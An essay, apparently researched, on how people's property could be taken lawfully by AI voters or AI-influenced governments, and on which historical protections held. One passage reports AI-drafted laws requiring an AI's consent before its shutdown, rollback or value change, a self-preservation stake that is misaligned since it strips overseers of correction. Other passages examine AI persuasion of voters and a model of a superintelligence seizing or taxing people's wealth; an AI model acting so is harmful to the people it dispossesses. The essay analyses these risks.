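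Votes can also depend on property, as in many blockchain networks, where people vote with the digital tokens they own. Copying a voter then adds no votes, because the copies share the same tokens. But the richest voters gain control, and they can use it to take property from the rest. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) names Steem, a social media network, among the networks that use such voting despite known risks of takeover. In March 2020 the entrepreneur Justin Sun, who had bought the company behind Steem, replaced the network's elected operators with the help of exchanges that voted with their customers' tokens. In May the new operators changed the software to take about $5 million worth of tokens from 64 accounts, many belonging to Sun's opponents. The network's voting rules allowed this, and the owners had too few votes to stop it.

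Shulman and Bostrom also suggest designing AIs so that most of them want to protect the rights of humans and would build later AIs the same way. They note that societies already support costly minorities, including white rhinos and the British royal family. Such an electorate would be safer for owners than any of the rules in the table, but the same method could produce voters who wanted the opposite. People would depend on whoever designed the AIs, and elections could no longer correct the designer's mistakes.

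### Influence without a vote

AIs could affect people's property by persuading voters, even in elections where only people vote. If 52 per cent of voters would reject a proposal in a referendum, changing the minds of one in 25 of those opponents would reverse the result. In *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025), people talked to an AI that argued for a candidate. Before the 2024 American presidential election, an AI that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters towards her by about 4 points on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters shifted by around 10 points. Hackenburg et al. (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AIs were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

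Experiments on AI persuasion may overstate its effect on elections, because they measure stated opinions rather than votes and their participants have agreed to listen. In a real campaign, each side could also have its own AI, and the effects might partly cancel out. Property owners would be hard to persuade to support a tax on human property, but many of the measures that have ruined owners were popular with most voters. A campaign for a higher land tax, for example, could truthfully promise cheaper homes.

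Access to good AI advice may also be unequal. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) argues that one person, one vote rests on the assumption that citizens bring roughly equal mental ability to a decision. Industrial wealth didn't threaten that assumption much, because owning a factory didn't make anyone a better thinker. If some voters had the best AI models and others had none, their influence would be less equal even though each still had one vote. A pensioner might need such a model even to notice that a change in a price index would cut her pension.

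Legislators already use AI to draft laws. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed an ordinance that ChatGPT had written. It stopped the city from charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. The law was harmless and helped owners, but the councillor who proposed it told his colleagues how it was written only after it passed. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced a plan to use AI to write and revise laws, which it hoped would make lawmaking up to 70 per cent faster. Faster drafting would leave owners less time to find an exemption or definition that hurt them.

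The rules AIs draft for AIs may hint at their leanings. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) examined 40 drafting sessions and found consent clauses in 35, covering every model family tested. Some clauses would require an AI's consent before anyone restored it to an earlier version, rewrote its values or shut it down. The paper traces the idea to human law on medical treatment and personal data, so the models may have been adapting familiar rules rather than pursuing interests of their own. Such drafts could still shape the law if busy legislators accepted them.

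AIs could also vote on people's behalf. *One Person, One Bot* (2025) proposes that every citizen should have an AI that reads each bill and votes on it according to the citizen's preferences. Copying an AI would not create extra votes, because each citizen would still have only one. But a few companies might supply most of the AIs. If 60 per cent of citizens used the same model, and it voted wrongly for one in ten of them, always in favour of the same side, 6 per cent of all votes would wrongly go to that side. People could correct this by checking their AI's votes, but they would be using the AI because they had no time to read the bills.

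Something close to this is already possible in company votes. Large fund managers such as BlackRock let some investors choose how the fund votes their shares, but few people have time to study thousands of proposals. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) suggests AIs that learn each investor's preferences and vote accordingly. In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management business said it would stop using outside advisers on American shareholder votes and use its own AI system, Proxy IQ, to analyse more than 3,000 annual meetings. Company law doesn't require voters to read the proposals, so AIs can decide such votes without any new rights. In the Dole buyout, which passed with 50.9 per cent of the independent shares, software that cast 1 per cent of them could have decided the result.

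## Whether gradual, lawful losses would alarm other owners

An AI majority could have the votes to take people's property and still choose not to. If its members owned property too, they might worry about losing it the same way. Assadi builds his argument on this worry in *The case for AI property rights*. He thinks AIs should be able to earn wages and own shares, land and bonds. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers.

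### Why AIs with property might leave people's property alone

Assadi asks why the other 49 states don't seize Alaska's wealth, which he puts at roughly $1 trillion outside federal property. They could do it lawfully by amending the constitution, and they would easily win a civil war. He thinks they hold back partly because they care about Alaskans, but mainly because taking everything from one state would make people elsewhere fear that theirs was next. Those people would work and invest less, which would leave less for anyone to buy. The gain would also be small, since Alaska's wealth comes to about $3,000 for each of the other 340 million Americans.

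He cites Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks took over industry without compensation and requisitioned crops, as evidence that this fear can wreck an economy. In his AXRP interview, he said that industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. But Russia was also fighting a civil war just after a world war, so expropriation can explain only part of the collapse.

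Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, doubted that fear would protect people who produce nothing. He suggested that AIs could agree to take property only from owners who did no useful work, so every working AI would know it was safe. Assadi replied that few AIs could count on staying useful. He imagined three grades of AI doing different jobs. Once better models had made the weakest grade obsolete, those AIs would be living off their savings, like people. The strongest AIs might never become obsolete, but they would employ the others, who might strike or ask for higher pay if they felt threatened. Assadi's argument goes further than Salib and Goldstein's case for AI rights, because the protection it describes would hold even if nobody wanted to buy human labour.

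The argument depends on three conditions. There must be many AIs, because a single AI that could do everything for itself would have no other owners to alarm. Change must be slow enough for AIs to build up property under human law first. AIs must also be imperfect at coordinating, or they could agree to rob people and guarantee one another's safety. Assadi expects all three conditions to hold. He gives a 5 to 10 per cent chance that AI ability explodes because AIs improve their own software. He also thinks that AIs would still keep secrets from each other and struggle to bind their future selves to a bargain.

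Assadi is less confident about partial losses. When Filan asked whether people might lose, say, a tenth of their property in a war, Assadi thought this much more likely if AIs had no property rights, but he expects wars and revolutions to continue either way, and some people to lose property in them. Filan also suggested that one AI's attempt to take human property could lead others to try. If each of 200 AIs had a 0.5 per cent chance of trying, the chance that at least one would try is 63 per cent, and the others would then have less reason to hold back. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, but suggested that AIs might police each other.

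These concessions are about violence rather than taxes or inflation, but one of Assadi's historical examples is closer to gradual expropriation. President Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to take up modern farming, which Assadi thinks would have let them live on perhaps a tenth of their land. The government would have pressed them to sell the rest in return for ploughs and training, and recognised their borders around what remained. Assadi considers the plan economically rational, though he doesn't claim it was just. If he is right, a government could take nine-tenths of a people's land without causing the fear his argument relies on.

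Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell's co-author on *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argues on his blog, Dwarkesh, that people should give AIs a stake in existing laws while people still own the computers, factories and power contracts. He thinks AI companies could build their own civilisation in the desert but would grow faster by leasing what people have. Any AI that left would fall behind those that stayed, unless human rules became too burdensome.

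Patel compares the result to the way workers support retired people. An American with a six-figure salary pays roughly 20 per cent of it to the old, some of whom are millionaires. Few would do this out of kindness, but paying is easier than becoming an outlaw or emigrating. At a tax rate of 99 per cent, many would leave. Patel therefore thinks AIs would put up with moderate taxes that funded an income for people.

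One of Patel's readers objected that AIs wouldn't need to leave, because they could challenge these transfers in court and change the system legally. AIs with a stake in the legal system would have a reason to preserve it, but also to use it against anyone whose income they had to pay for.

### A precedent that threatens only people

Assadi's argument works only if AI owners see people's losses as a threat to their own property. They might if everything people own were seized. But an AI that owned servers and no farmland would learn little about the safety of its servers from a selective tax on farmland. Slow inflation would worry AI lenders but not AI borrowers.

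Two of Assadi's own examples support this objection. President Andrew Jackson abandoned Jefferson's approach and drove the Cherokees from their land, which, according to Assadi, made other tribes much less willing to trust American promises. Those tribes were in the same position as the Cherokees, whereas white landowners had no reason to fear the same treatment. Assadi also cites Martin Niemöller, the German pastor who wrote the poem that begins "First they came". Niemöller at first supported Hitler and turned against the regime only when it began to persecute Christians of Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation.

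The size of the threat also matters. Suppose an AI could increase its wealth by 5 per cent by supporting a measure against human owners, but the precedent might later leave it with only a tenth of its original wealth. If it cares only about the average result, it should support the measure as long as the chance of that loss is below about 5 per cent. An AI that valued every doubling of its wealth equally would support the measure only if the chance were below about 2 per cent.

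A rule that anyone who doesn't work can lose everything might well exceed both limits, since most AIs could become obsolete. A farmland tax might add almost nothing to the risk. Spreading a measure over fifty years doesn't by itself make it more worthwhile for the AIs, because each step brings a smaller gain as well as a smaller risk. Spreading it out does help if owners ignore small steps, or if the AIs can stop as soon as others become alarmed.

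Some people in online debates reply that others could use the same methods against the AIs that started it. They add that groups often leave each other alone even when they could gain by taking something, as Americans do with the Amish. Sceptics answer that this depends on how much AIs dislike risk and how much they gain from investment, trade and specialisation. For example, if most AIs did similar work, they could easily replace a trading partner who had become too frightened to invest.

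The reply has some force even against selective taxes, because AIs would have specialised property of their own. A majority of newer AIs could put a heavy tax on old computer chips, which only older AIs still used. An older AI that had watched people lose their farmland might therefore oppose selective taxes in general. But people live with many such taxes without opposing them all. For example, many governments tax cigarettes at more than they cost to make, and bakers don't expect a similar tax on bread.

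A legislature can impose a selective tax without distinguishing human owners from AI owners, because it only has to name a kind of property. Such a tax would therefore be possible even if, as some people hope, AIs' gradual entry into the property system made it hard for a later government to tell the two apart.

### The gold clauses and the stock market

Nobody can yet observe how AI owners would react to lawful losses, but human investors have been through many. The cancellation of the American gold clauses is a useful test because it was sudden and covered an enormous amount of debt. In *Is it Better to Forgive than to Receive?*, Kroszner (1998) studied how prices moved when the Supreme Court let the cancellation stand in February 1935. Chicago Booth's summary of the study, *Is It Better to Forgive than Receive?*, reports that corporate bonds rose by an average of 0.89 per cent, although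 their owners had just lost a claim to 69 per cent more money. Shares in companies with debts returned 5 per cent that day, compared with 3.5 per cent for companies without debts.

Kroszner's explanation is that the ruling prevented a wave of bankruptcies. About $100 billion of long-term bonds had gold clauses, and enforcing them would have added $69 billion to people's and companies' debts, more than the country's yearly output of roughly $60 billion. Lenders could expect to recover more from a company that owed less and stayed solvent than from one that the extra debt had bankrupted. The weakest companies' bonds and shares rose most, as we would expect if he is right. Government bonds with gold clauses fell, because investors had little doubt that the government could have paid in full.

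Price changes around a ruling combine investors' relief about debts with any alarm about property rights. If relief added 6 per cent to a share's price and alarm removed 1 per cent, the share would still rise by 5 per cent. Companies without debts provide a partial check, since they needed no relief. Their shares rose too, so any new alarm was smaller than the benefit investors expected from a healthier economy. But Congress had cancelled the clauses twenty months earlier, so prices may already have reflected some alarm before the ruling.

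Gomes, Kilic and Plante (2023) found in *Leverage Risk and Investment* that the companies that would have owed the most if the court had restored the clauses reduced their investment in 1933 and 1934, then recovered after the ruling. This risk accounted for a third of the disinvestment by public companies in those two years. The result supports Kroszner's explanation, but comparing more and less exposed companies would miss any alarm that affected all of them equally.

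The government's lenders had more reason to feel cheated, but Edwards, Longstaff and Garcia Marin (2015), in *The U.S. Debt Restructuring of 1933*, found that most of them kept lending. Demand at Treasury auctions was as strong as before, after adjusting for the type and size of each issue. When holders of maturing gold-clause bonds were offered new bonds without the clause, they exchanged more than 80 per cent of their holdings. Edwards and colleagues estimate that the loss of the clause reduced this share by about 7 percentage points. After the devaluation, bonds without the clause yielded between 0.04 and 0.08 percentage points more than bonds with it, a difference of at most 80 cents a year on a 1,000-dollar bond.

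Investors showed some signs of alarm. They rushed into dollar bonds issued by Britain, France and Switzerland, whose yields fell to nearly zero. The small gap between the two kinds of American bonds may also understate how much investors distrusted the government, because someone who distrusted it would have wanted more interest on both. Edwards and colleagues think investors saw the cancellation as an "excusable default", which a government makes because of a severe shock and not to cheat its lenders.

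In Chicago Booth's account, Kroszner contrasts this episode with Argentina, which broke the peso's link to the dollar at the end of 2001 and then converted dollar loans and deposits into pesos. The United States had treated all gold clauses alike and at the same time, and its courts were independent. Argentina used different exchange rates for small and large debtors, which Kroszner thinks probably created unnecessary chaos. The two crises differed in too many other ways for the comparison to prove this. But if a government sets a separate rate for each group, everyone has reason to wonder what rate they will get next time.

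### Japan's boom after its levy

Japan took far more from its richest owners than the United States did, through the capital levy of 1946 and land reform. Its real national income then grew by about 8.8 per cent a year from 1953 to 1971, more than twice the American rate over a similar period. By the late 1950s, the Japanese were saving and investing about twice as large a share of their income as before the war. If people feared another levy, the fear did not prevent this growth.

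Japan's growth is weaker evidence than the American studies, because nobody knows how fast the country would have grown without the two measures. It could adopt foreign technology, and millions of former tenants now owned the land they farmed. Savers could also see that the losses had followed a military defeat and that the occupation had ended in 1952.

Eichengreen explains in theory why a levy might do so little harm. Saving and investment need not fall afterwards if the levy responds to a kind of emergency that people had anticipated, that outsiders can verify, and that the government couldn't have caused. A lost war comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. A shortage of land for data centres would not, because a legislature could cause the shortage by approving more data centres.

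In its 2013 review of past levies, the International Monetary Fund also played down the damage to trust, concluding that the levies' failure to reduce debt was more notable than any loss of credibility. *Taxing Wealth and Enrichment* quotes this conclusion, which relied on Eichengreen's incomplete survey.

### Lenders who charge more after a large loss

The best evidence of alarm comes from governments that failed to repay foreign lenders in full. Economists long thought that lenders soon stopped penalising these governments. *To Pay the Piper* (Catão and Mano, 2015) describes studies of emerging markets in which governments paid up to 4 percentage points more interest when they first borrowed again, but almost nothing extra two years later. Most earlier studies had recorded only whether a government had defaulted, so they treated a loss of 5 per cent the same as a loss of 80 per cent.

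Cruces and Trebesch (2011), in *Sovereign Defaults*, measured creditors' losses in all 180 government debt restructurings with foreign banks and bondholders between 1970 and 2010, in 68 countries. They defined each loss as how much less the new payments were worth than the old ones, and the average was 37 per cent. They then compared these losses with how much more interest investors wanted from 47 countries than from the American government between 1993 and 2010.

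In one of the main estimates, a loss of 40 per cent was associated with extra interest of 2.7 percentage points in the first year after the deal and almost 1.3 points in the fourth and fifth years. Governments took 2.3 years on average to borrow abroad again after losses below 30 per cent, and 6.1 years after larger losses. When lenders had lost more than 60 per cent, the government was more likely than not to still be shut out of foreign borrowing after ten years.

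Cruces and Trebesch adjusted for each country's debt, growth, credit rating and politics, but they acknowledge that the same troubles may cause both a large loss for lenders and a long exclusion from borrowing. Research by Graf von Luckner and others makes this more plausible, because it finds that the deepest losses follow wars, revolutions and the break-up of empires, which would frighten lenders even if the government had paid in full. The link between larger losses and higher borrowing costs is well documented, but it is less certain how much of it is punishment by lenders.

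Even if all the extra interest were punishment, a government might still gain by defaulting. Suppose it cuts 100 units of debt by 40 per cent and then borrows another 100. If it paid the first year's extra 2.7 percentage points of interest for five years, the punishment would cost 13.5 units, while the default would save 40. Losing access to loans could cost much more, but only if the government still needed to borrow.

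The investors in this study were lending to the governments that had imposed the losses, so they were in much the same position as the victims. The study doesn't show that owners of factories or farmland feared for their own property. This fits the objection to Assadi's argument, because the clearest alarm in the record came from people who could expect the same loss.

Losses can still harm other people without alarming them. When banks hold a lot of their own government's bonds, a default weakens the banks, and they lend less to everyone else. Governments also seem to default less often when their own banks hold a lot of their bonds. AIs that borrowed from such a bank would have a similar reason to want the bonds repaid, whatever they thought about human savers.

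### A model in which a superintelligence chooses between theft and tax

Thompson (2026), an economist at the University of Mississippi, uses game theory to examine this question in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*. He assumes an AI that is far more capable than people, cares nothing about their welfare, and wants something they own, such as zinc. If human governments can punish theft harshly and would find it worth doing, the AI trades rather than steals. He then weakens people's position in the model step by step.

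In the next case nobody can punish the AI, but people can take their business to a rival AI that would steal less. In the case after that, they can't escape at all. The AI's choice has the same form in both. It can take everything now, for a gain of S, and receive only a smaller amount, s, in each later year because people have left or stopped producing. Or it can take a moderate amount, T, every year. It prefers the moderate amount if

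δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

where δ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much the AI values a unit next year compared with a unit now. Suppose taking everything yields 10 in the first year and 1 a year afterwards, while a moderate tax yields 4 every year. The AI then chooses the tax if δ is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects AIs to pass this test easily, because software has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies in the future. He concludes that people lose everything only if they can't punish the AI, can't leave and face an AI that is impatient.

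In his last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People respond by producing no more than they need to survive, so there is almost nothing to steal. An AI that is patient enough then pays in advance for the zinc it wants.

The model is less reassuring about gradual expropriation than it sounds. In the two middle cases, the AI takes part of people's output every year and gives nothing in return. The model predicts heavy taxes instead of total seizure, and doesn't specify how much people would keep beyond what persuades them to stay or carry on producing.

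People who produce nothing would be worse off still. Suppose they own farmland that robots work. If the AI seizes it, the harvest stays the same, and the AI still gets at least the 4 units a year that the tax would have brought in. With s equal to 4, the condition becomes 6δ ≥ 6, which is impossible for any δ below 1, so the AI does better by taking everything, however patient it is. Thompson avoids this problem by assuming that people still make something the AI wants, because its own computing power has better uses. In his model, the victims punish the AI by leaving or producing less. People who produce nothing would need other owners to punish it for them, and the model doesn't include those owners.

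### Which measures would cause alarm

Other owners' alarm seems to depend most on whether they could suffer the same loss. The following guesses assume that AIs own shares, machines, cash and bonds, but no homes, farmland or pensions.

| Measure | AI owners who could expect the same loss | Likely alarm among AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Seizing everything owned by those who don't work | Any AI that might become obsolete | High |
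| A surprise levy of 50% on all shares | All AI shareholders | High |
| Repaying government bonds at half their value | AIs that lend to governments | High among lenders, low elsewhere |
| Inflation of 8% with capped interest rates | AIs with cash or bonds, while AI borrowers gain | Mixed |
| A farmland tax that rises every year | Almost none | Low |
| Lower state pensions | None | Low |
| A tax of 80% at death | None, unless deletion counts as death | Low |

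Other features of a loss can raise or lower the alarm. Lenders seem to react more to large losses than to small ones, which favours a government that takes a little each year. They are also more forgiving when the government can point to an emergency it didn't choose. A rule that treats all similar claims alike in a single step probably worries people less than a series of special rates, though the evidence for this is thin. A measure that relieves many debtors can make other owners richer, so they may welcome it even if they dislike the precedent.

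Alarm protects people only if the alarmed owners can penalize the government. Investors did this by charging more interest or refusing to lend. AIs could also refuse to work, but they would have to be willing to give something up in response to a loss that people had suffered.

In the example holding, this protection would be strongest for the 40 units of shares, if AIs owned shares in the same companies and the law treated all shareholders alike. For the 20 units of bonds and deposits, it would depend on whether the most influential AIs were lenders or borrowers. The 30 units of land and housing and the 10 units of pension claims would get the least protection, although they include the home and income a retired person needs most.

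## Protections, and which of them have held

Owners need their own protections if their losses would alarm nobody else. They can already buy some, such as land, inflation-linked bonds or contracts under another country's law. People have to write others, such as a rule that all property must bear the same tax, into a constitution while they still control its contents.

### Real assets and indexed claims

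Land, buildings and shares are the obvious protection against inflation. In 1923, German farmers and landlords kept their property while lenders lost nearly everything, and those who had borrowed did best. The owner of the example holding could also borrow. If they owed 20 units at the same fixed rate that their 20 units of bonds and deposits earned, inflation would reduce the real value of both equally. But banks charge borrowers more than they pay savers, and a borrower whose income falls can lose the house. A legislature can also restore debts that inflation has wiped out, as Germany did with a quarter of the value of mortgages.

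Real assets gave much less protection when governments acted on the assets themselves. Vienna's landlords kept their buildings but lost the rent, and Japan's landlords had to sell their farmland for very little. Holding a mixture of assets doesn't help if several things go wrong at once. The Parisian heir in Piketty and colleagues' calculation owned real estate, bonds and shares in equal parts, and war, inflation and taxes reduced all three.

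Spreading property across countries limits how much any one legislature can take. Suppose someone keeps a quarter of their wealth in each of four countries, and each government has a 10 per cent chance of seizing the quarter held there. If the governments decide independently, the chance of losing everything is 1 in 10,000. If all four follow the advice of the same AI, that chance could be as high as 1 in 10.

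Indexed bonds and pensions suit people who can't tolerate swings in share prices, but their value depends on whoever controls the index, as Argentina's bondholders and Britain's pension funds found. They also don't protect against a debtor who can't or won't pay. Greece had issued an inflation-linked bond under English law that ran until 2057. According to Zettelmeyer and colleagues, investors exchanged €0.67 billion of the €1.78 billion outstanding under the terms of the general debt exchange of 2012. Greece settled the rest separately, on terms that its finance ministry described as better for Greece. Zettelmeyer and colleagues presume that the remaining holders were Greek institutions, which may have received something else in return.

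### Greek bonds under foreign law

A contract under foreign law protects its owner against a government that rewrites its own law. The Greek parliament's 2012 act let two-thirds of voting bondholders impose lower payments on the rest, but it applied only to bonds under Greek law. About €20 billion of the bonds in the offer were under English law. Their terms already allowed a majority to accept lower payments, but the holders of each bond voted separately, as *Governing law and the Greek debt restructuring* (2012) explains. The paper was published by the BIS, an international bank for central banks. If a bond of €400 million needed 75 per cent approval, an investor with slightly more than €100 million of it could block the cut. Blocking the pooled vote on the Greek-law bonds would have taken almost 600 times as much.

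Holders of €6.4 billion of bonds, nearly all under foreign law, refused the exchange and escaped it. In early April the Greek government was still saying it had no money to pay them in full, according to Treasury & Risk's *Greek Foreign Bond Changes Nixed* (2012). On 15 May it repaid €435 million in full on an English-law bond. Almost all of that bond reportedly belonged to Dart Management, a fund that had also refused deals offered by Brazil and Argentina. By July 2013, seven bonds with holdouts had matured, and Greece had repaid all seven in full.

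Greece continued to favour such lenders when it was short of cash. In July 2015 it paid €148 million to holders of bonds issued in Japan, two weeks after missing a €1.6 billion payment to the International Monetary Fund. An analyst quoted in IBTimes UK's *Greece makes €148m repayment on Samurai bonds* thought Greece did this because rating agencies could treat a missed payment to private lenders as a default, but didn't treat missed payments to the Fund that way.

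The lawyer Sebastian Grund, who compared the lawsuits that followed the exchange, says Greece paid the holdouts because it feared a decade of litigation like Argentina's. It could afford to pay them because there were so few. Cutting the face value of their bonds by the same 53.5 per cent would have saved about €3.4 billion, whereas the exchange had already reduced Greece's debt by about €107 billion. If all the bonds had been under foreign law, Greece couldn't have paid everyone. So this protection works best when few owners rely on it.

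Foreign courts did little for people whose bonds were under Greek law. In 2016, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled against three German savers who had bonds of €110,000, €50,000 and €8,000. Grund reports that the highest civil courts in Germany and Austria rejected all such claims, partly because international law gives states immunity for acts of public power. Even a creditor who wins abroad may collect nothing, because courts usually can't seize a foreign central bank's money and can't use a foreign state's power to tax.

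The investors who accepted the exchange got a stronger contract for what remained of their money, because the new bonds were under English law.

### Guarantees in a constitution

A constitutional guarantee protects owners from an ordinary majority, but not from one large enough to amend the constitution, as India's princes learned. Hungary's 98 per cent tax on severance pay shows how quickly a determined government can make such a change. According to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *N.K.M. v. Hungary* (2013), the Constitutional Court struck down the tax on 26 October 2010, and a new bill was introduced the same day. Parliament passed it three weeks later, along with a constitutional amendment that let the court review tax laws only on a short list of grounds, such as human dignity and freedom of religion.

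On 6 May 2011 the judges annulled the part of the tax that reached back five years, relying on human dignity, a ground still available to them. Parliament passed a narrower backdated version three days later.

People writing a guarantee today could require that any amendment also win a separate majority among human voters. AI voters then couldn't amend the guarantee on their own, as long as changing the amendment rule also required a human majority. This wouldn't protect owners from other people, and AIs could still persuade human voters to agree to an amendment.

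Some property guarantees should be removed, and one that nobody could ever change would protect unjust claims as firmly as it protects a pensioner's home. The US Constitution required compensation for property that the government took, and slaveholders used this to demand payment for people who were freed. *Slavery and Just Compensation in American Constitutionalism* explains that the Fourteenth Amendment ended the practice by forbidding both the national government and the states to pay for the loss of any slave.

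### Rules that require uniform taxation

A selective tax is dangerous because the majority doesn't pay it. Suppose AIs own 900 units of machines, people own 100 units of homes and farmland, and the government needs 20 units. If all property must be taxed at the same rate, the rate is 2 per cent and people pay 2 units. If the government can exempt machines, it can tax the rest at 20 per cent, and people pay all 20 units. To take 20 units from people under the uniform rule, the government would also have to take 180 from AIs.

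Many American state constitutions contain a rule of this kind, called a uniformity clause. Einhorn (2001), in *Species of Property*, found that southern states adopted the first ones to protect slaveholders. The law treated enslaved people as property, and most white voters owned none, so slaveholders feared that voters would tax this property heavily. A uniform rule prevented voters from doing this without taxing their own farms at the same rate. Commonplace's *Taxing the House Divided*, a review of Einhorn's later book, adds that northern and western states copied the clauses because they misunderstood their purpose. Although slavery was indefensible, the same method could protect a minority that owned homes and food-growing land.

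How much a uniformity clause forbids depends on its wording. *Constitutional Issues in Property Tax* (Holderness, 2025) describes nine types, while Connecticut, Iowa and New York have no such clause. Arkansas has one of the strictest, which forbids taxing one "species of property" more than another "of equal value". Virginia and Arizona require uniformity only within a class of property or taxpayers. A legislature that can choose the classes can put homes and servers in separate ones and tax them at different rates.

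Several states have loosened strict uniformity rules so that different classes of property can be taxed differently. North Carolina's older constitution required local taxes to be uniform on all property that it didn't exempt. Since 1971 the legislature has been able to divide property into classes, according to the North Carolina General Assembly (2026). In Ohio, voters took movable property out of the uniform rule through the "classification amendment", which let the legislature tax some kinds of movable property more than others or exempt them, according to *Kroger Co. v. Schneider*. Kansas assesses some movable property at 30 per cent of its value, but exempts farm machinery, livestock and the stock of merchants and manufacturers, according to the Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes. Legislators could easily present adding robots and computers to such exemptions as support for industry.

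Courts have narrowed some clauses further. California's constitution makes the property of telephone and power companies taxable "to the same extent and in the same manner as other property". The companies complained that they paid higher rates than others, and between 2023 and 2025 four appeal courts ruled against them. Holderness reports that the judges read the words as making the property taxable without requiring an equal rate. In a case brought by Delta Air Lines, Oregon's supreme court held that the state's uniformity clause adds only one requirement of its own, that a tax be the same throughout the territory. The state could therefore tax intangible property, such as software or a brand, when an airline owned it but not when most other businesses did.

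Pennsylvania's judges have been stricter. Pittsburgh charged visiting athletes and performers 3 per cent of what they earned in its stadiums, while residents paid 1 per cent. The city argued that residents also paid a 2 per cent school tax. The state's supreme court refused to count that separate tax, which only residents could owe, and struck down the charge because the city gave no concrete reason to treat the two groups differently. The ruling is encouraging because it protected people who had no vote in Pittsburgh. But the visitors did the same work in the same stadiums as resident athletes, and a court would much more easily see a difference between a house and a data centre.

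The federal constitution adds little protection. Courts give most tax laws only "rational basis" review, so a plausible reason is enough to uphold them (Michael, 2018, *Taxation and Equal Protection*). In 1989 the US Supreme Court ruled for a coal company in West Virginia, where state law promised uniform taxation but an assessor had valued recently sold land at its purchase price and left neighbouring land at outdated values. Three years later the Court upheld large differences between similar homes in California, where voters had deliberately chosen to value homes mainly by when people bought them. The federal constitution may therefore protect owners when an official departs from state tax law, but it will rarely protect them from the law itself.

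Arkansas's wording could be a starting point for a clause to protect people from an AI majority, but it covers only land and physical goods, so it would have to be extended to software. The clause would also need to cover more than property tax, or a legislature could tax food or estates at death instead. Uniform rates would make it harder to exempt ordinary homes, so any exemption for them would have to go into the constitution too. A tax clause also can't stop a legislature from reducing the value of land by regulation.

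### Sharing property with someone powerful

Owning the same thing as a powerful institution should help, since the institution will resist any measure that hurts it. This failed in Greece because the most powerful holders of government bonds could swap theirs before the law changed. The European Central Bank and national central banks held more than €56 billion of the same bonds as private savers. On 15 February 2012, Greece agreed to exchange the central banks' bonds for new ones with the same value, interest and payment dates but different serial numbers. Eight days later, parliament passed the law that let a majority vote of bondholders bind the rest.

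More than 200 savers, mostly Italians, asked the European Union's courts for €12 million in compensation from the European Central Bank for their losses on Greek debt in 2012. The General Court of the European Union rejected their claim because it held that the savers and the bank weren't in comparable situations, since the bank was acting in the public interest and the savers wanted a return on their money, according to the court's *The loss suffered in 2012 by the private holders of Greek debt* (2015). Agence Europe's *Dismissed action against ECB by private investors who suffered losses during restructuring* reports that the same court dismissed another claim in May 2019 and found that the losses weren't a disproportionate infringement of the right to property.

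The exemption existed because a central bank that forgave a government's debt could be accused of financing that government, which European law forbids. But an AI-run fund that paid for power stations could also seek an exemption by claiming to act in the public interest. People who rely on a powerful co-owner for protection would therefore need a rule, agreed in advance, that no owner can swap its holdings into an exempt class before a loss.

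### Who escaped, and whether they needed outside help

The table collects cases in which some owners avoided all or part of a loss.

| Who escaped | The loss | How they avoided it | Help from outside the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holders of €6.4 billion of Greek bonds | Face value cut by 53.5%, 2012 | Separate votes on foreign-law bonds, and Greece's fear of lawsuits | Yes, for nearly all |
| European Central Bank and national central banks | The same cut | An exchange for identical bonds before the vote | Yes, through European institutions |
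| Greek banks | The same cut | New capital, paid for with European loans | Yes |
| German landowners and companies with debts | Inflation, 1914–1923 | They owned real assets and owed paper marks | No |
| West German property owners | A levy of 50%, 1952 | Thirty years to pay, during inflation and fast growth | No |
| Rich English families | Estate duty of up to 80% | Trusts, gifts and hidden wealth | Only for money kept abroad |
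| Holders of Argentine growth-linked securities under English law | A payment that Argentina avoided for 2013 | A judgment in London | Yes |
| Dismissed Hungarian civil servant | A tax of 98% on part of her severance pay | A judgment in Strasbourg and €11,000 | Yes |

Most owners who protected their property through a contract or a right needed help from an outside court or state. These outsiders could help because they were independent of the government and could withhold something it wanted, such as access to lenders. Owners would lose that help if AIs or the companies that run them controlled every major government. A milder version of the same problem could arise if judges in many countries relied on the same few models for legal advice.

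The ways owners escaped without outside help may also be hard to repeat. Hiding wealth would be harder if AIs checked every account. West German owners benefited because parliament chose to give them generous payment terms. Borrowing at a fixed rate against real assets would still protect people from inflation, but not from a land tax. So people would have reason to want more direct control over their property than a contract or a court can give them.

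### How much control to give people over capital

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares proposals for sharing income once AIs can do nearly all the work. It focuses on how much control each proposal gives people over the machines and companies that produce the income, and leaves aside how much tax the state collects.

People have least control if they rely on gifts from rich owners. A universal basic income gives them slightly more. They can vote for politicians who tax and regulate the companies, but they lose this influence if their votes stop counting or the companies leave. A sovereign wealth fund gives them more control because the state owns shares, so it can vote at company meetings and receive dividends even from a company that moves abroad. With universal basic capital, people own the shares themselves and receive the dividends directly. Trammell and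 Ho treat physical control as the strongest form. Each person would own particular machines or buildings with a kill switch, which lets them redirect the equipment, shut it down or even destroy it.

They admit that the options can't be neatly ranked by how much control they give people. A democratic fund that used its votes aggressively might influence companies more than millions of small shareholders could. The control people get from universal capital also depends on its terms, since they might get shares without votes, or shares they couldn't sell. Individual ownership doesn't guarantee that the state will leave the assets alone, since Argentina, Hungary and Poland all took over savings that workers had thought of as theirs.

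Trammell and Ho think payments to people who produce nothing need not end. Every rich country already supports many old, disabled and destitute people. If one rich citizen cheats on taxes, the others in effect punish him, because their taxes fund the courts and officials that make him pay. They keep paying because they would face the same punishment if they stopped. Robot owners could in principle support everyone else in a similar way, even without a law, if each refused to do business with owners who didn't give.

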